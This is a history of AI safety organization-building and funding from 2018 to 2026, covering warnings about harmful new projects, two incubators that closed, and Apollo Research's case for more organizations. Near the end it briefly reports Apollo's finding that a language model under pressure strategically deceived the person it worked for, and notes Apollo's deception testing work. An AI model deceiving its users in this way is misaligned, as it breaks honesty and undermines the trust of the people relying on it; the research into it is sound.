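# The turn toward incubating and funding new AI safety organizations, 2023 to 2025

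## Early advice to be careful about starting new projects

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. Some of its organizations do technical research on how to make AI systems follow their users' intentions, how the systems work inside, and whether they behave dangerously. Others work on policy and governance, advising governments and companies on rules for AI. AI companies also employ safety researchers, but many of the independent groups are nonprofits that depend on donations.

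Until about 2022, people who advised and funded AI safety organizations often warned would-be founders that a badly judged new organization could set the whole field back. Between 2023 and 2025, these warnings gave way to incubators (programs that help would-be founders find an idea, co-founders and initial funding) and a wider set of funders. In 2026, the largest funder publicly called for founders.

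### A small field with few funders

The field was tiny when the warnings first appeared. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, put total spending in 2016 at about $6.6 million, with the largest share going to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that spending was about $9 million in 2017. By 2019, effective altruists alone were spending about $40 million a year on AI safety. Members of this movement try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good, and they supplied much of the field's money and many of its staff.

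Most of the donations came from a handful of sources. The largest was Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It is funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and *AI safety funder bulletin* ranks it first in the field by a wide margin. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away the money of the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, came second. The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants. It is named after longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a leading moral priority, and older writing often uses "longtermist" for a group of causes that included AI safety. The *Overview* puts the median AI safety grant at about $257,000 for Coefficient Giving, $100,000 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $25,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund was not fully independent of Coefficient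 Giving, which provided about 40% of its money in 2022.

A fourth funder, the FTX Future Fund, gave roughly $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022. Its money came from the fortune behind the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and it closed when the exchange went bankrupt that November. So a group that needed a few hundred thousand dollars to get started usually had two or three funders to ask.

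Much of the advice these founders had heard came from 80,000 Hours, a London nonprofit that researches which careers do the most good. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, 37.1% of the effective altruists who responded counted its website among the biggest influences on their ability to do good, just behind personal contacts at 38.7%. Its advice to be careful therefore reached a large share of possible founders.

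It had also been telling them to join. In June 2017 it published a guide to careers in AI policy by Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Oxford, and released an interview with him, *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists and policy experts*. Daniel Dewey, who then worked on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, described its strategy as "field building" in a talk, *Potential risks from advanced AI*. The people who urged caution wanted the field to grow, but they worried that it would grow through the wrong projects, or through good projects run by the wrong people.

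### The idea of a fragile field

*Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse* (Wiblin and Lempel, 2018) set out that worry at length for readers of 80,000 Hours on 16 October 2018. Robert Wiblin was then the organization's director of research. 80,000 Hours has since edited the article, which now discusses the COVID-19 pandemic and the collapse of FTX, both of which came after 2018. But the core of the argument was already in the 2018 introduction, which 80,000 Hours quoted in *New article*, its announcement of the original.

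80,000 Hours advises people to choose problems that are very important and that few others are working on. The argument for caution is that both features make mistakes more harmful. Setting back work on a very important problem is very bad, and when only a few people work on it, each has an outsized influence on the field's reputation, on whether others want to join, and on early decisions that people who join later will have to live with. Wiblin and Lempel called such fields "fragile" and gave the reduction of extinction risk as their example.

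A novelist whom nobody will publish has at worst wasted some time, but a project in a fragile field can also do damage outside itself. People in the field call this downside risk, meaning the chance that a project leaves the world worse off than if it had never started. A project that spends its grant and produces nothing has failed, but it may have done no harm in this sense.

Whether a new project has helped depends on what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with a first-year medical student who gives first aid to an injured pedestrian. The student seems to be helping, but a passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone has taken charge and doesn't call. The patient is treated by a novice instead of a doctor, and the student never finds out.

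Some fields carry much more of this risk than others. The present text places global health among the safer fields because it is enormous, its reputation is settled, and people can often measure whether a program works. It describes AI policy and strategy as perhaps the "very riskiest" area that 80,000 Hours recommends, because people dispute whether the problem is real, the field has no established reputation, success is hard to measure, and a central goal is to coordinate groups whose interests conflict.

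Each reason applies directly to new organizations. A legislator who first hears about catastrophic risk from AI through a group that has not thought its proposals through may dismiss the whole subject as eccentric and refuse to meet a better-prepared group the next year. If the first group cannot measure its effect, it won't learn that it should stop. And where companies and governments already disagree, an opponent can present one group's blunder as typical of everyone who worries about AI.

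The announcement does not quote the sentence about AI policy, so it may have been added later. But the opinion was current in 2018. Later that October, Max Dalton and Jonas Vollmer, two organizers in the movement, gave a talk in London on how to avoid doing harm with a project. The effective altruism wiki's entry *Accidental harm* lists the talk beside the article. They too said that it is hard to damage the field as a whole in global development, and that it is much easier to do more harm than good in AI policy.

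### Costs beyond the budget

The 2018 authors thought that if a funder gave a new group $100,000 and the group achieved nothing, the loss could be much larger than the $100,000.

One reason for caution was reputation. Outsiders tend to judge a small field by whichever example comes to mind, so one group's mistakes hurt other groups too, even without a scandal. 80,000 Hours describes an enthusiast who takes a half-formed plan to every wealthy donor who might be interested. The donors turn it down and become less willing to meet the next person with a similar idea. Mediocre work can also put people off, though more slowly, if it is the first thing a promising student reads.

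The FTX passage, added later, supports the claim that reputational damage spreads. The exchange's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, had presented himself as an effective altruist, and the fraud charges against him hurt every cause he had supported. The case is weaker evidence about new nonprofits, since FTX was a giant company and a major donor. According to the same text, a low-profile project is unlikely to attract much attention if it fails.

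A project can also crowd out a better one, because once a group announces that it will work on a problem, other people assume the problem is being handled. 80,000 Hours gave itself as an example, saying that its announcement that it would research careers delayed others in effective altruism from trying. Vollmer said that after somebody starts a national effective altruism group, a second person in that country is much less likely to try, even if they would have done it better. The worst case is a group that announces itself and never really gets going, because it does no work and still keeps others away.

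Early choices can also be hard to undo. In its first years, 80,000 Hours promoted "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary), partly because the idea got easy publicity. It later said several times that most people should not do this, but many people still believed it was the organization's main advice. Fast hiring is similarly hard to undo, since an organization can reverse it only by firing people.

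Dalton added that new projects can take up other people's time. Intentional Insights had marketed itself to effective altruists in ways that many of them found spammy. He considered the time that senior staff at other organizations spent persuading it to stop one of the larger harms. Vollmer thought this loss of time was especially harmful because the movement was already short of experienced managers.

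These mechanisms are plausible, and the authors had seen several of them first-hand, but they are thin evidence about AI safety organizations. The examples come mostly from career advice, movement building and medicine, and none shows how often a new AI safety group does harm. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) offered a more general reason to worry in *Counterproductive altruism*. Effective altruists often argue that the best projects do vastly more good than ordinary ones. The two philosophers replied that the same arguments suggest a few projects do orders of magnitude more harm than projects that are merely ineffective. If they are right, a funder could back many harmless failures and one disaster, and the disaster would account for most of the total effect. This is a reason to look hard at the worst case, but it does not establish that any particular applicant is likely to cause one.

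### The unilateralist's curse

The argument so far concerns founders with poor judgment, but a second argument applies even when everyone's judgment is decent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) develops the idea behind it, which the same three had circulated in a 2013 working paper.

Suppose several people could each take some step alone. All of them want what is best for everyone, and each privately estimates whether the step would do good. Some estimates will be too high and some too low. If the step would really do harm, it will still happen if just one person overestimates its value by enough, even though the average estimate may be quite accurate. The more people who could act, the more likely it is that one of them will make this mistake. Harmful steps therefore happen too often, although nobody is selfish and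 the group as a whole has no bias toward action. Wrongly holding back does less damage, because if one or two people pass up a good step, somebody else will probably take it.

Their clearest historical example is the introduction of rabbits to Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century there were almost no wild rabbits there, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, expecting them to provide some hunting and do little harm. His decision alone was enough for rabbits to multiply and ruin large areas of farmland, however many other people had held back.

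Founding an organization can follow the same pattern. Suppose nine people consider starting a public campaign about AI, conclude that it would backfire, and drop the idea without telling anyone. A tenth person sees only that no such campaign exists and takes this for a gap. The article therefore recommends that anyone who finds a neglected approach in a fragile field ask why more experienced people have not taken it.

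The curse applies imperfectly to new organizations, because hardly anyone can build one alone. Dalton noted that a founder has to persuade funders and staff, who make their own judgments, and he was comfortable with a norm that people should just try to raise money and hire. Vollmer mostly agreed, but still worried about founders charismatic enough to win support they should not get. Funders are a stronger check when there are few of them. If two or three dominate, their doubts can stop a project, but if twenty decide separately, the founder needs to persuade only the most enthusiastic, and the curse can then apply to the funders.

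Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone, by talking to the others, giving weight to their disagreement, or deferring to the group. Dalton favored a version of this that was something like a majority vote, since waiting for everyone to agree would block too many good projects. The current version of the article is stricter, and advises dropping a project if a significant minority of informed people expect it to do significant harm. It adds that a founder has little reason to stop merely because colleagues find the project unpromising.

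Critics have questioned how far the theory should guide conduct. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites Bostrom and colleagues' own concession that the historical record does not support their principle. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* accepts the mathematics but stresses its assumption that people act on their own estimate without considering what they can infer from other people's inaction. Someone who does consider this, and lowers her estimate accordingly, is much less exposed to the curse, as the original paper also discusses. On the critics' view, the curse gives a would-be founder reason to reconsider and consult others, but not to give up.

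### What the authors advised

Neither the article nor the speakers in London advised against starting projects altogether. Dalton complained that discussions of the subject tend to reduce the question to "doing projects is good" or "don't do projects", when the answer lies in between. He and Vollmer listed benefits that a simple tally of results would miss, such as the skills a founder gains and what others learn about which approaches work.

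Their practical advice was to learn the field, choose a project that suits one's skills, ask for criticism and act on it. The current 80,000 Hours text is more specific, suggesting at least one to three years of work in an area before leading a high-stakes project, preferably starting under supervision at an established organization. The amount of checking should rise with the stakes, so someone pressing for a major change in government policy needs far more than someone running a few events at a university. People who already have the training and contacts should perhaps take on the risky projects that others should avoid.

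This advice is sensible, but it was hard to follow in such a small field. It depended on established organizations having room to train newcomers, and few did. It also meant that every prospective founder asked the same experienced people for an opinion, when, according to Vollmer, those people's time was among the movement's scarcest resources. For people who could not find training or contacts, this text suggests that safer problems may be the better choice.

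In the 2018 introduction, Wiblin and Lempel predicted that cautious people, who needed the warning least, would take it most to heart. In the current text, they name the discouragement of valuable projects as one of their biggest concerns about the article. If they were right, the warning could have left a worse pool of founders by turning away careful people while reckless ones went ahead. Critics can examine the record of a harmful organization, but not of one that a careful person decided not to start, so advisers and funders who set the bar too high would have had little way of finding out.

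## Two incubators that stopped, in 2021 and 2023

Jade Leung started the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project partly because she worried that effective altruists were being too cautious about new organizations. She ran it with Ben Clifford and Rebecca Kagan from April 2020 until they closed it in May 2021. They wanted to find out how to help start more nonprofits, companies and smaller projects that would improve the long-term future. AI safety was one of several areas they covered, along with biological risks, making civilization more resilient, and building the effective altruism movement.

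Coefficient Giving gave Leung $180,000 in February 2020 and added $500,000 that September. The Long-Term Future Fund set aside another $200,000 for grants to founders, but most of that money went unused. The Centre for Effective Altruism was the fiscal sponsor, meaning it legally hosted the project and handled its money. The team never had a public website, so many effective altruists first heard of the project from the retrospective its leaders wrote after closing it. By their count, the project spent about $300,000 and took two years of full-time work.

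### A year of pilots

The team began by surveying people to find potential founders, and more than 250 responded in June 2020. Most were committed and somewhat entrepreneurial, but fewer than 25 had a strong record in both entrepreneurship and longtermism. Forty interviews in early 2021 produced similar results. The standard was not especially demanding, since the team counted one or two years of work in a relevant area as longtermist experience.

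In the summer of 2020, Leung also advised three existing organizations on strategy. They rated the sessions as very useful, but she concluded that she had mostly sped up discussions they would have had anyway, and that they could probably have found help elsewhere. The team decided that an incubator should focus on starting new organizations.

Its main attempt to do so was a part-time fellowship in the fall of 2020. Ten fellows spent about 16 hours a week for ten weeks looking for an idea and testing it, with weekly coaching and introductions to advisors. One dropped out, five worked alone, and four formed two pairs of co-founders, which made seven founding groups. Each group could pitch for up to $100,000 in seed funding. The four evaluators included Claire Zabel of Coefficient Giving and Jonas Vollmer, who had warned about harmful projects in London two years earlier.

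Five groups applied. The evaluators rejected two and made offers to three:

- Josh Jacobson accepted $53,000 for six months to research practical ways of protecting people and making them more productive, such as improving air quality and preparing for nuclear war or earthquakes.
- A team exploring outreach for effective altruism could have $30,000 for three months. The project's leaders expected it to decline.
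- One person could have $16,000 toward a change of career, instead of money for the venture they had pitched. The leaders expected this person to decline too.

The fellowship cost about $80,000 and took 1,300 hours of staff and advisor time. It produced one funded person, whose subject was not AI.

When a reader asked whether larger offers would have changed the outcome, a team member replied that the panel had more than $300,000 available and that money had not limited its decisions. The outreach team had been offered more than it requested. But the evaluators did not fully trust the fellows to make their ideas work alone, and preferred to fund them for short periods and check in often. The project's leaders later admitted that they had been too enthusiastic about the fellows and had not properly challenged them on the limits of their expertise.

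One round of a part-time program is a small test. The team chose that format because it was quick to set up, and said it was more focused on learning than on early successes. A full-time program with more experienced people might have done better.

In the spring of 2021, the team tried starting with ideas instead of people. It picked 15 ideas from existing lists, most of them described in one sentence to a few paragraphs. For each idea, it found a patron, a respected member of the movement who could advise a founder, and then looked for someone to take the idea on. Of the 50 people it approached, 90% replied and 24%, about a dozen, applied to be the founder.

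Only one of the 15 ideas reached the stage where its patron evaluated possible founders. Some patrons lost enthusiasm as they discussed the details. Some ideas needed more research to show whether they were worth pursuing. Others needed more support than the team could promise, because it did not know how long it would exist. The pilot suggested that capable people would consider someone else's idea, but that few ideas were ready to hand over.

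### The dispute over a Y Combinator for longtermism

Leung, Clifford and Kagan thought it would be a mistake to create a Y Combinator for effective altruism, though effective altruists often suggested that the movement needed one. Y Combinator is a Californian program that invests a small sum in each of a large batch of startups, coaches their founders for a few months and introduces them to other investors.

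One reason was the small number of potential longtermist founders, which they estimated to be only in the hundreds, compared with tens of thousands in the technology industry. They also estimated that there were fewer than 20 longtermist startups. A program that mainly selects the best of many applicants would have few to choose from. Ideas were also harder to test. A software company can release a rough product and see whether customers pay for it. Someone who wants to influence AI policy may have to predict the effects years ahead, and gets no comparable signal if the prediction is wrong.

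They also thought a longtermist project could do at least as much harm as it might have done good, whereas an investor who backs a failed startup loses only the investment.

This weakens the case for funding many founders in the hope of one great success, because that strategy depends on the failures being harmless. An investor who puts $100,000 into each of ten companies loses $900,000 if nine go bankrupt, but still comes out far ahead if the tenth returns $5 million. If a donor gives the same amounts to ten AI policy groups, and one of the nine that fail does as much damage as the successful group does good, the donor has spent $1 million for no net benefit.

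The three leaders therefore preferred specialized programs. They would have liked to see "foundries", in which people with experience in one area, such as AI safety, develop ideas themselves and launch organizations to carry them out. They were skeptical of any incubator whose staff lacked that experience, because the staff would have to judge whether a given founder could safely carry out a given idea. Outside experts could advise on the idea but would not know the founder as well.

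The longest objection came from An1lam, a commenter who had discussed the retrospective with the blogger Applied Divinity Studies. An1lam thought the project had become too much like ordinary effective altruism, with plenty of research and strategy but not enough building. An1lam also thought it was too strict to require a background in both longtermism and entrepreneurship, because a program like this existed to produce such people. Nick Bostrom had not founded an institute before the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Y Combinator had also faced a smaller pool of founders when it started, and could help enlarge it.

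An1lam called the concern about downside risk "real but overblown", and argued that a funder should ask whether each project, or at least the whole set of projects, has positive expected value, rather than reject every idea that could do harm. Expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, good and bad, each weighted by its probability. Another commenter, who had previously warned about accidental harm, mostly agreed.

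Leung conceded that building up a field did not require everyone in it to be experienced already, and said her team had only meant that few people were ready to found a substantial organization right away. She also thought effective altruists could learn a lot from startups. She wanted founders to show that they had thought carefully about the risks of harm, which she said was different from avoiding risky projects altogether. She would support a project if it still had high expected value and its founder had found reasonable ways to reduce the danger, and she thought most funders in the movement would too. But given the stakes, she worried more about founders taking too little care than too much.

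Her main remaining objection to the Y Combinator model was that people rarely proposed longtermist projects that they could test and expand like a software product. She thought an incubator would therefore need more help from experts and a slower process. Another commenter made the same point, saying that people tended to come up with yet another donation app.

By the end, An1lam thought the two agreed much more than they disagreed. Both accepted that a risky project could be worth funding if the likely benefits were large enough. They still disagreed about how common and how severe the harm would be, and neither had figures. An1lam had noted that this was hard to discuss without examples, and Leung agreed. An1lam's examples of first-time founders all came from organizations that had lasted, so they show that inexperienced people can succeed but not how often they do.

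### From megaprojects to AI projects

Less than a year after the project closed, the new FTX Future Fund sought almost the opposite of small grants with frequent check-ins. *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) called for ambitious projects, especially ones that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. It also tried regranting, in which a funder gives individuals budgets to grant at their own discretion. *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* offered budgets of between $250,000 and a few million dollars, and the first group had 21 people. Having so many grantmakers made funding easier to get but weakened the check that a few cautious funders had provided. This funding ended when FTX collapsed that November. Funders' willingness to back new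 organizations had risen sharply and fallen again before most of the later incubators existed.

Rethink Priorities, a nonprofit research organization, went through the same rise and fall. In January 2022 it set up a team under Linch Zhang to help create "megaprojects", projects that might reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. By the end of November, the team had spent about $721,000, according to Rethink Priorities' summary of the year. The team had already been moving toward smaller projects, partly because it found cost-effective ones much more easily. The crash then greatly reduced demand for large ones.

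The team became the Existential Security Team, and Ben Snodin led its work on incubation. In its published strategy (Rethink Priorities, 2023), the team planned to spend 65% of its time helping people start projects and most of the rest on research. In June 2023, four of its researchers dropped that research to work only on incubation, and limited themselves to AI for the rest of the year. Most of their best ideas already concerned AI, and growing public awareness of AI's risks seemed to have made progress on them more likely. They aimed to launch one promising project by the end of October.

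The team researched ideas, looked for founders, and then supported them as they got started. It collected about 300 ideas from other people and its own discussions, and scored them with a model that weighted several criteria. Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* lists these as impact, cost, downside risk (the subject of the warnings described above), how easily someone could run a pilot, and how neglected the area was. The team also expected to abandon some ideas after closer research because they might do harm.

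Of the 300 ideas, the team studied 19 seriously and took four as far as looking for founders. One became a new organization. Snodin estimated that the work took about 2.5 staff-years between April and December 2023, and thought that five full-time people with similar skills might launch about two projects a year. At the team's 2022 average of about $159,000 per staff-year, 2.5 staff-years would cost roughly $400,000, not counting about $65,000 in starting money for the new project.

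This leaves out an AI advocacy project that the team ran itself, which took another 0.4 staff-years. Snodin thought the project had done some good but did not describe it in detail. The team also published a list of 20 promising ideas and a proposal for a group to plan for AI crises, both of which others could use.

The team also wanted to try hiring a "founder in residence" for a year to study an area, find an idea and start an organization. Rethink Priorities asked for the money on Manifund, a website where donors fund charitable projects. Austin Chen, who helps run the site, liked the team's general approach but doubted this part of it. He knew of no outstanding technology company that had begun this way, and he said a Y Combinator batch of founders without ideas seemed to have gone badly. Snodin replied that nonprofits might work differently and that the idea was worth testing, but the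 team never tested it.

### The project that Rethink Priorities launched

The one new organization was meant to help students worried about AI get into US policy careers. In September 2023, Rethink Priorities advertised for one or two founders to run events such as policy competitions, introduce students to mentors and explain how such careers work. It promised support through a first pilot and a stipend of $4,500 to $6,500 a month for full-time work. After that, the founders would have to raise their own money.

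It chose Coby Joseph, who had business experience and had founded a university-based nonprofit, and Aishwarya Saxena, a lawyer who had worked on climate and nuclear law. They had not worked together before. According to Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*, they were to design and run a pilot over four to six months from January 2024. Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 for salaries and support and hoped other donors would reimburse it.

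The project also received $25,000 for the pilot's expenses through Manifund from Renan Araujo, who had worked on the incubation team. He disclosed that the idea had come from his team's research and that he would help oversee the project. He argued that this would let him steer it closely, and that other funders could not decide before January. The grant is weak evidence that anyone outside the incubator wanted to fund the project, though his reasons for making it may have been good.

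What happened next is unclear. The founders do not appear to have published any results from the pilot, and Manifund still lists the grant as active without a progress report. Rethink Priorities' *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, from December 2024, names six projects it supported that year. The pilot is not among them, although the list is incomplete. Rethink Priorities had hoped the pilot would eventually become a large program, but it probably ended or stayed small, since a large program would have left more public evidence.

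Rethink Priorities did better as a host for projects that already had founders. In 2024 it sponsored or incubated seven projects, with combined forecast spending of $6.45 million. They included Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, and Epoch, which studies trends in AI. These founders mostly needed someone to handle payroll, hiring and taxes. Rethink Priorities later said that former members of its incubation team were continuing their work under a new name. By the time of the Manifund grant, Araujo and his colleague Jam Kraprayoon were working at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which Rethink Priorities also hosted.

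### Why the two incubators stopped

The immediate cause of the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project's closure in 2021 was staffing. One of its three leaders left in the fall of 2020 for an unexpected job offer, another decided to go to graduate school, and the third did not want to continue alone. These decisions were mostly personal, but one leader also doubted the program's value, and according to the project's retrospective, some or all of them might have stayed if the work had looked more promising. Rethink Priorities, by contrast, still had a full team when it changed course in December 2023.

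Funding was a much bigger factor in the second closure. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project had received far more money than it spent, whereas Snodin listed the funding situation first among his reasons for stopping the second incubator. Funders were setting a higher bar than he had expected, even after allowing for the changes since mid-2022, and were more skeptical about incubators in particular. They also took longer to decide. This made it harder to pay founders or keep the team going, though the team had not yet approached every possible funder. Scarce funding also weakened the case for incubation, because a new organization would compete with existing ones for the same grants.

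Both teams thought there were too few good founders, but this is harder to establish. Snodin found few candidates with the right skills, such as detailed knowledge of US policy careers, but he was unsure how much to conclude from this. His team had run only one full founder search and could offer only modest pay for a few months, so experienced people may have existed but not applied. The 2020 surveys are better evidence of a shortage, since respondents did not have to give up a salary, but the team had promoted them only moderately and thought it had missed many people.

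The shortage of ideas that were ready to use is clearer, because both teams started with long lists and got very little from them. A longer list would not have helped much. Snodin's team sometimes chose an area that looked neglected and then found that other groups were already working there. In other cases an existing organization could have added the project to its own work, so no new one was needed. He came to doubt the scoring model, and thought his team should have spent more time learning what leading people in AI safety believed was missing, or building expertise in one area before looking for projects. Leung and her colleagues had recommended much the same in 2021, when they argued for incubators run by specialists.

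Neither team gave fear of harm as a main reason for closing, but it made several of these problems worse. Funders preferred short, supervised grants partly because they worried about untested founders, and such grants are less attractive to someone leaving a secure job. Snodin wrote that AI projects had an unusually high potential to do more harm than good, so their founders needed a strong personal motivation to reduce extreme risks. This ruled out many experienced entrepreneurs who were new to the subject, one of the groups his team had first hoped to recruit. He did not say how many ideas the team dropped because they might do harm, so it is unclear whether this caution prevented any damage or only reduced the number of launches.

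Snodin did not rule out incubating AI safety organizations. He expected funding for AI safety projects to improve significantly within one to two years, by late 2024 or 2025, and advised people considering starting an incubator to found something themselves first. He also listed methods his team had not tried, such as training a group of possible founders together and letting them test who worked well with whom. Charity Entrepreneurship did this for new charities, and Catalyze Impact would later do it for AI safety.

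## Apollo Research and the 2023 case for more organizations

Apollo Research, one of the projects that Rethink Priorities hosted, announced its launch on 29 May 2023. The London group planned to test whether AI models deceive the people who develop and use them. In September its co-founder and chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argued that the field needed many more organizations, because it was turning away far more capable people than it hired.

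Snodin's team had been short of founders, whereas Hobbhahn was mostly talking about researchers and engineers who wanted a job. A field can have many such job seekers and still lack people to start the organizations that would employ them.

### An unusually large start

Apollo Research listed eight starting members in its announcement. Many had worked together before, and they already agreed on what to study. They planned to split their work between building tests of how a model behaves when it could deceive someone and interpretability, the study of how a model works inside. The founders hoped to eventually combine the two and become an outside auditor for the companies that build the most advanced models.

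Another group, ARC Evals, was already testing models for a wide range of dangerous abilities. Apollo's founders planned to study deception in more depth, but they thought a second independent team would be worth having even if both did the same work.

Apollo had enough money to begin, but estimated that it was $1.4 million short for the first year and could use a further $7 million to $10 million in total. Coefficient Giving recommended $1,535,480 for startup costs that June, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023). That is about $190,000 for each starting member. Regrantors later added $335,000, and Coefficient Giving made a further grant of $2,178,700 for general support.

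So a new group could raise substantial money even in the year Snodin's team found funders unusually strict. Apollo offered funders an experienced team with a plan, whereas an incubator asked them to pay for a search.

### Hobbhahn's argument

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn (2023) wrote in a personal capacity and warned that he was biased because he had just started such an organization. He thought that people should normally join an existing group, learn there and help it grow, but argued that AI safety was not in normal circumstances.

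His main evidence was the people AI safety groups were rejecting. Apollo was in the middle of a hiring round, and he thought its applicants alone could staff a handful of new organizations. Many of them had jobs at top software companies or could get them. Training programs were also turning away strong applicants, and some graduates of those programs could not find full-time work.

He guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places. The lower figure covers people who could contribute meaningfully within a month of starting a job, and the higher one covers people who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He said he had no solid method and had based the range on hiring he had seen at Apollo and elsewhere.

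The guess could easily be too high, because one person may apply to several organizations. Someone rejected by Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research would look like three wasted candidates if each hiring round were considered separately. But some talent was clearly going unused. One commenter, a data scientist who had led a team, described a year and a half of independent research and many rejections, and later added that the post had led to a good position.

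Independent research was the usual alternative to a job, and Hobbhahn considered it a temporary solution for a few people. Grants were hard to get, and people with families or established careers were rarely willing to take the risk. Many people also worked better in a team.

He then argued that failed organizations did little harm. Most of their staff would otherwise not have worked on AI safety, and some would have joined teams making AI more capable. If a group closed, its staff could take what they had learned to another one. He did not accept that new groups would keep good people from the safety teams at large AI companies, since those companies could offer more money, computing power and status to anyone they wanted.

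This covers staff better than money. Hobbhahn suggested that funders offer "starter packages" of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for groups of up to five to work for about a year. Ten full-sized groups would cost $5 million to $15 million, and if six failed, they would account for $3 million to $9 million of that. Hobbhahn put total funding for AI safety in the high tens of millions of dollars a year, so the expense was affordable but not trivial. Snodin's worry that new groups would compete with existing ones for the same grants still applied. Evaluating the groups would also take time, and Coefficient Giving replied that it was short of staff and set a higher bar for new organizations than for individuals.

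Hobbhahn also proposed a smaller package of $250,000 to $500,000 to fund five people for six months. They could find out whether they worked well together, then expand or disband. This resembles the short grants that the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project had offered, but he wanted funders to accept junior teams with only a reasonable plan. He thought funders could avoid most groups that might do harm by checking the leaders' motives and how closely their research was tied to making AI more capable.

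### How fast the field would have to grow

Hobbhahn called his argument about speed fairly speculative. He cited the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people, and the Apollo space program, which employed about 400,000. He estimated that between 100 and 500 people were working full time on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He reasoned that if alignment was about as hard as those projects, the field had to grow roughly a thousandfold.

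His own figures are consistent with growth of anywhere from 260-fold to 4,000-fold. Both projects also employed large numbers of construction and factory workers, so their size is a poor guide to how many researchers a problem needs.

How fast this growth had to happen depended on timelines, or estimates of when AI will match or exceed people at most important work. Hobbhahn cited Ajeya Cotra, who handled technical AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving. Her latest public estimate gave a 50% chance that by around 2040 there would be transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. That left roughly 15 years for three tenfold increases, or five years for each.

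He expected it sooner, by 2033 or earlier, and concluded that the field should grow tenfold every two years. A thousandfold increase over ten years requires tenfold growth only every 3.3 years, but he chose a faster pace because he wanted the first two tenfold increases completed within three to five years, so that people had time to gain experience and take on slower research.

| Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Basis |
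|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 10.3 years | Kidd's figure for deployed research talent |
| 1.58 times | 5 years | Thousandfold growth by about 2040 |
| 1.78 times | 4 years | A pace Hobbhahn thought a handful of existing groups could manage |
| 2.00 times | 3.3 years | Thousandfold growth between 2023 and 2033 |
| 3.16 times | 2 years | The pace Hobbhahn wanted |

His case for growing the field by adding organizations depends on his belief that existing groups could grow tenfold in four years but probably not in two. He offered no data for this. A commenter who had once preferred expanding existing groups gave reasons to agree: large groups are harder to manage, change direction slowly, and let one team's mistakes damage the reputation of the others.

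Apollo reached the pace he wanted for a while. It went from 7 to 15 full-time staff in about eight months, equivalent to growing 3.1 times in a year. But that needed only eight more people, and growth soon slowed. Apollo hired five more in the second half of 2024, equivalent to about 1.8 times a year if nobody left.

The field as a whole seems to have grown much more slowly. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd (2025) estimated that the amount of research talent at work was growing by a factor of only 1.25 a year. Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a program that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. He wanted the field to grow between tenfold and a hundredfold in eight years, but at that rate it would grow only about sixfold. He said AI companies had been growing by a factor of two to three a year.

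Kidd did not explain how he arrived at 1.25, and described the post as "hot takes" with less support than he would have liked. He did have direct knowledge of applications to MATS, where those from mentors were growing by a factor of 1.5 a year and those from would-be researchers were growing faster. The program accepted 4.3% of applicants in summer 2025, compared with 33% in summer 2022. This fits Hobbhahn's claim that talent was going unused, but it does not confirm his range, since many of the applicants may not have been suitable.

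A critic in the comments doubted that headcount was the right measure. He thought the typical MATS participant had become a worse contributor to the field and understood less about why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd replied that mentors' ratings and measures of technical skill had risen, and that the program had moved from theory toward experiments. The critic answered that mentors might now be looking only for machine learning skill. If so, the field could grow at Hobbhahn's pace without making much more progress on the problems the critic cared about.

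Forecast dates have since moved closer. On 30 September 2026, Hobbhahn testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. Cotra was forecasting a different event, and Kokotajlo has long expected faster progress than most people, so comparing the two dates exaggerates how much opinion has shifted.

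Measurements of what AI can already do are better evidence than forecasts or impressions. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, reported that Anthropic's Claude was leading 26% of the company's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Claude made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. In 2023, Hobbhahn had relied on a forecast and his own sense that it was too slow.

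Shorter timelines make growth more urgent, but they also leave new organizations less time to become useful. Apollo's best-known result came 18 months after its launch. A similar group started in January 2027 and progressing as quickly would reach that point in mid-2028, a few months before Kokotajlo's date. By late 2026, short timelines therefore gave some people a reason to join an existing group rather than start one.

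### Apollo's work from 2023 to 2025

Apollo presented its first prominent result in November 2023, at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its researchers showed that a language model under pressure could strategically deceive the person it was working for. The UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, later hired Apollo to build deception tests. Before OpenAI opened a service that lets customers train its models further, it had Apollo look for weaknesses in the service.

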